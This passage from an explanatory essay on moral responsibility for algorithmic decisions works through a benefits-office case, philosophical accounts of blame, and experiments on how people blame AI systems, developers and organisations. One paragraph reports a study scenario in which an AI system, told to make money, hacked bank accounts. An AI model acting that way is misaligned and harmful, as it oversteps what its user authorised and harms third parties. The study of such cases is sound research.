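Rubel and colleagues also separate wronging people from harming them. They think Eric Loomis may have received the same sentence he would have received without a COMPAS score, but that the court still wronged him by not letting him understand how it had evaluated him. An organisation can therefore be responsible for wronging someone even if the software did not change the result. If Daniel had been ineligible for some other reason, the council would still have owed him a true account of why it refused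 him.

Suppose the council in Daniel's case had decided to cut spending and asked the vendor to make the software stricter. If its letter to Daniel said that "the assessment tool" found his income too high, the council would be laundering its own policy through the software. The recommendation-only defence usually shifts responsibility from the software to the people who use it, as when Workday says that its customers decide whom to hire. The council could do both by telling Daniel that the software assessed his claim and telling a court that Ruth decided it. A simple test for laundering is whether an organisation gives everyone the same account of who made the decision.

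Even an accurate explanation may shift responsibility onto the claimant. Lima and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations can give people a false impression of control over an algorithm. A letter telling Daniel that he would have qualified with £400 less a month is true, but it makes the refusal sound like a result of his own choices.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of working out who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. It can persist even when no information is missing. Suppose that Ruth, with 60 claims a day, would have clicked past any warning, and that with only 30 claims a day but no warning, she would have had no reason to suspect the income figure. The vendor can then truthfully say that a warning alone would have changed nothing, and the council can say the same of a smaller caseload. Daniel would still have lost his flat if either party alone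 had behaved better, so neither looks responsible unless we judge their failures together.

| Account | What went wrong | Who deserves the blame | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | The software did something nobody could foresee | Nobody, or nobody fully | The vendor's test results |
| Moral crumple zone | The council punished Ruth for an error she had little chance of catching | The people who designed her job and the software | Daniel's note on the first page |
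| Agency laundering | The council presented its own policy as the software's finding | The council | A letter in which the council explains its policy |
| Many hands | Several failures combined | Several people, in shares that are hard to determine | Proof that one party could have prevented the refusal alone |

More than one account can be true of the same case. The council may present its own policy as the software's conclusion when it writes to Daniel, and then blame Ruth when a newspaper calls. Only the gap account conflicts directly with the others, which all assume that somebody deserves blame.

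### A reason to welcome responsibility gaps

Most writers want to close responsibility gaps, but Mainz and colleagues argue that there is at least one reason to welcome them. In their main example, which also concerns benefits, a government has to choose between human officials and an AI system that decides claims alone. They assume that both make the same number and kinds of mistakes, and that nobody would be fully responsible for the AI system's mistakes.

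They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. It can lead to punishment, blame and guilt. More controversially, they think it makes a person's life worse even if nobody ever finds out. They ask us to imagine that our daughter Anna and another girl, Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One of them attacked the other, who acted in self-defence, and no one will ever know which. We would still hope that Anna was not the attacker. If wrongdoing is bad for wrongdoers, the government has a reason to choose the AI system, because the same claimants suffer either way but with the AI system no official becomes a wrongdoer.

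This is only one reason among others, and Mainz and colleagues accept that it may be best to avoid gaps in most real cases. They also answer the objection that automation prevents people from being responsible for good decisions. Suppose that every right decision about a job applicant earns 10 points and every wrong one loses 10. Deciding rightly about two applicants would then score 20, the same as deciding rightly about three and rejecting a fourth out of racial prejudice. Most of us would prefer to have done the first, so avoiding wrongdoing seems to matter more than doing right.

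This argument is convincing for racial prejudice, but most errors in a benefits office are more like Ruth's. If she lacked the control and knowledge to catch the mistake, she is not responsible for wrongdoing, and replacing her with a machine only spares her unfair blame. If she had both, she could have avoided the wrong, and the council could have helped her by giving her more time. The argument therefore applies mainly to culpable mistakes that the council has no better way to prevent.

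The assumption that the number of errors would stay the same is also doubtful. Officials who must answer for mistakes have a reason to look for them. If nobody has to answer for the AI system's mistakes, the council has less reason to pay for tests, and errors may increase. Claimants would also lose the chance to hear someone explain an error and apologise for it. A modest benefit to a few officials does not seem to justify these harms.

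Software that only recommends does not relieve Ruth of responsibility, because she still signs. She risks becoming a wrongdoer and has poor means of avoiding it. If Mainz and colleagues are right that this is bad for her, the council has a further reason not to use her as a check in name only. It should give her the time and information to review claims properly, or stop claiming that she reviews them.

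### Whom people blame in experiments

Jurors, voters and newspaper readers, as well as philosophers, form opinions about who deserves blame. In a 2021 study, Lima and colleagues asked 200 people in the United States about advice to bail judges. Each participant read eight short descriptions based on real defendants in Broward County, Florida. An AI program advised the judge in half of them, and another human judge did in the rest. The judge always followed the advice. Participants then rated the adviser on eight kinds of responsibility, such as blame, liability and the duty to justify the advice.

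Participants in the study blamed AI and human advisers to a similar extent, though not much in either case. They saw human advisers as having more authority, more of the necessary skills and more of a duty to protect people. For both kinds of adviser, they agreed most strongly that the adviser should justify its advice. So people seem to expect software to justify its advice even when it doesn't make the decision. But the study did not ask about the judge who took the advice, so it cannot show how people divide blame between adviser and decision-maker.

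Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked about the organisations as well. They ran three experiments with 1,153 participants in total. In one, a company's AI system rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In the others, a hospital's AI system classified Taylor as a non-critical patient, and after eight hours she either received medication or died. Participants rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the company or hospital deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme). The average ratings in the hiring experiment and the larger hospital experiment included these:

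| What participants read | AI system | Developer | Company or hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant rejected without explanation | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| Applicant rejected because she is a woman | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |
| Patient waited and received medication | 2.74 | 4.02 | 4.35 |
| Patient waited and died | 3.54 | 4.47 | 5.17 |

Discrimination greatly increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the AI system. A death had its largest effect on blame for the hospital. An innocuous explanation for the decision made no clear difference, although one argument for explainable AI is that it helps people hold the humans behind a system responsible.

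These experiments most resemble Daniel's case with Ruth removed. The AI system made the decision and the company or hospital deployed it, so there was no individual reviewer to blame. Participants' written comments hint at what might happen if there were one. Those who stressed that someone should oversee the AI system, or that its user was at fault, blamed the company or hospital about 0.45 points more than other participants did and the developer about 0.36 points less. The effect is small and correlational, but it suggests that attention to human oversight can shift blame away from the people who built a system, which is what a vendor using the recommendation-only defence would want.

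Leib and colleagues used real money to study how people judge someone who receives advice. Some participants made a selfish or generous choice with advice from an AI system, advice from a human, or no advice. Others could then spend some of their own money to punish them. Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, the punishers were more lenient toward those advised to be selfish and harsher toward those advised to be generous. They considered people who followed AI advice more responsible for a selfish choice than people who followed human advice, but punished both equally.

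If this result carries over to a benefits office, Ruth is partly protected when she follows bad advice and penalized when she rejects good advice. Both effects encourage her to follow the software, much as fear of blame does for judges in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. But participants in the experiment received advice to be selfish or generous, whereas the software misled Ruth about the facts. People may well be more forgiving of someone who acted on false information.

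The results differ when AI acts instead of advising. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI system more severely than the user on every measure, including blame. They also rated the AI system's ability to foresee the outcome at 67.9 on average, compared with 38.1 for the user. The user had asked for something harmless and had no chance to approve the method, so these results provide little evidence about Ruth, who saw the recommendation and signed it.

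### Why responsibility is not a fixed sum

The recommendation-only defence assumes that any responsibility Ruth bears reduces what is left for the vendor and the council. Compensation does work this way. If Daniel lost £6,000, he should get £6,000 in total, so whatever the vendor pays reduces what the council owes. Lima and colleagues suggest joint and several liability as a possible starting point for the law. Under this rule, Daniel could claim the whole amount from either the vendor or the council without first having to work out how responsibility is divided between them. They would then have to settle their shares between themselves.

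Blame, however, does not shrink when more people are found to share it. A burglar does not become half as guilty when the police catch his accomplice. Each party in Daniel's case also answers for a different failing, so finding the vendor at fault does not reduce Ruth's blame. The vendor hid a known error in an appendix, the council set a caseload that ruled out proper checks, and Ruth, in the version with the note, ignored what Daniel had told her.

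Participants in the 2023 experiments do not seem to have divided a fixed amount of blame among the three parties. When the company's AI system discriminated against Taylor, the average ratings for the parties added up to 13.5, compared with 10.7 when it gave no explanation. People who stressed the AI system's own role also blamed its developer slightly more. The evidence is limited because participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. Asking them to divide 100 points would instead have fixed the total by design.

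A regulator that can afford only one investigation has to choose whom to investigate, and the public may lose interest once someone has resigned. A vendor can therefore benefit from blaming the reviewer, even though her guilt would not reduce the vendor's.

One party's conduct can still affect how much blame another deserves, by changing what she could know or do. The vendor's silence partly excuses Ruth in the original case, because a warning would have given her a reason to open Daniel's records. Her excuse comes from her own lack of knowledge, so she would have it even if nobody ever held the vendor to account. The excuse would not help her if Daniel had explained the £400 on the first page of his form, because she needed no warning to read that.
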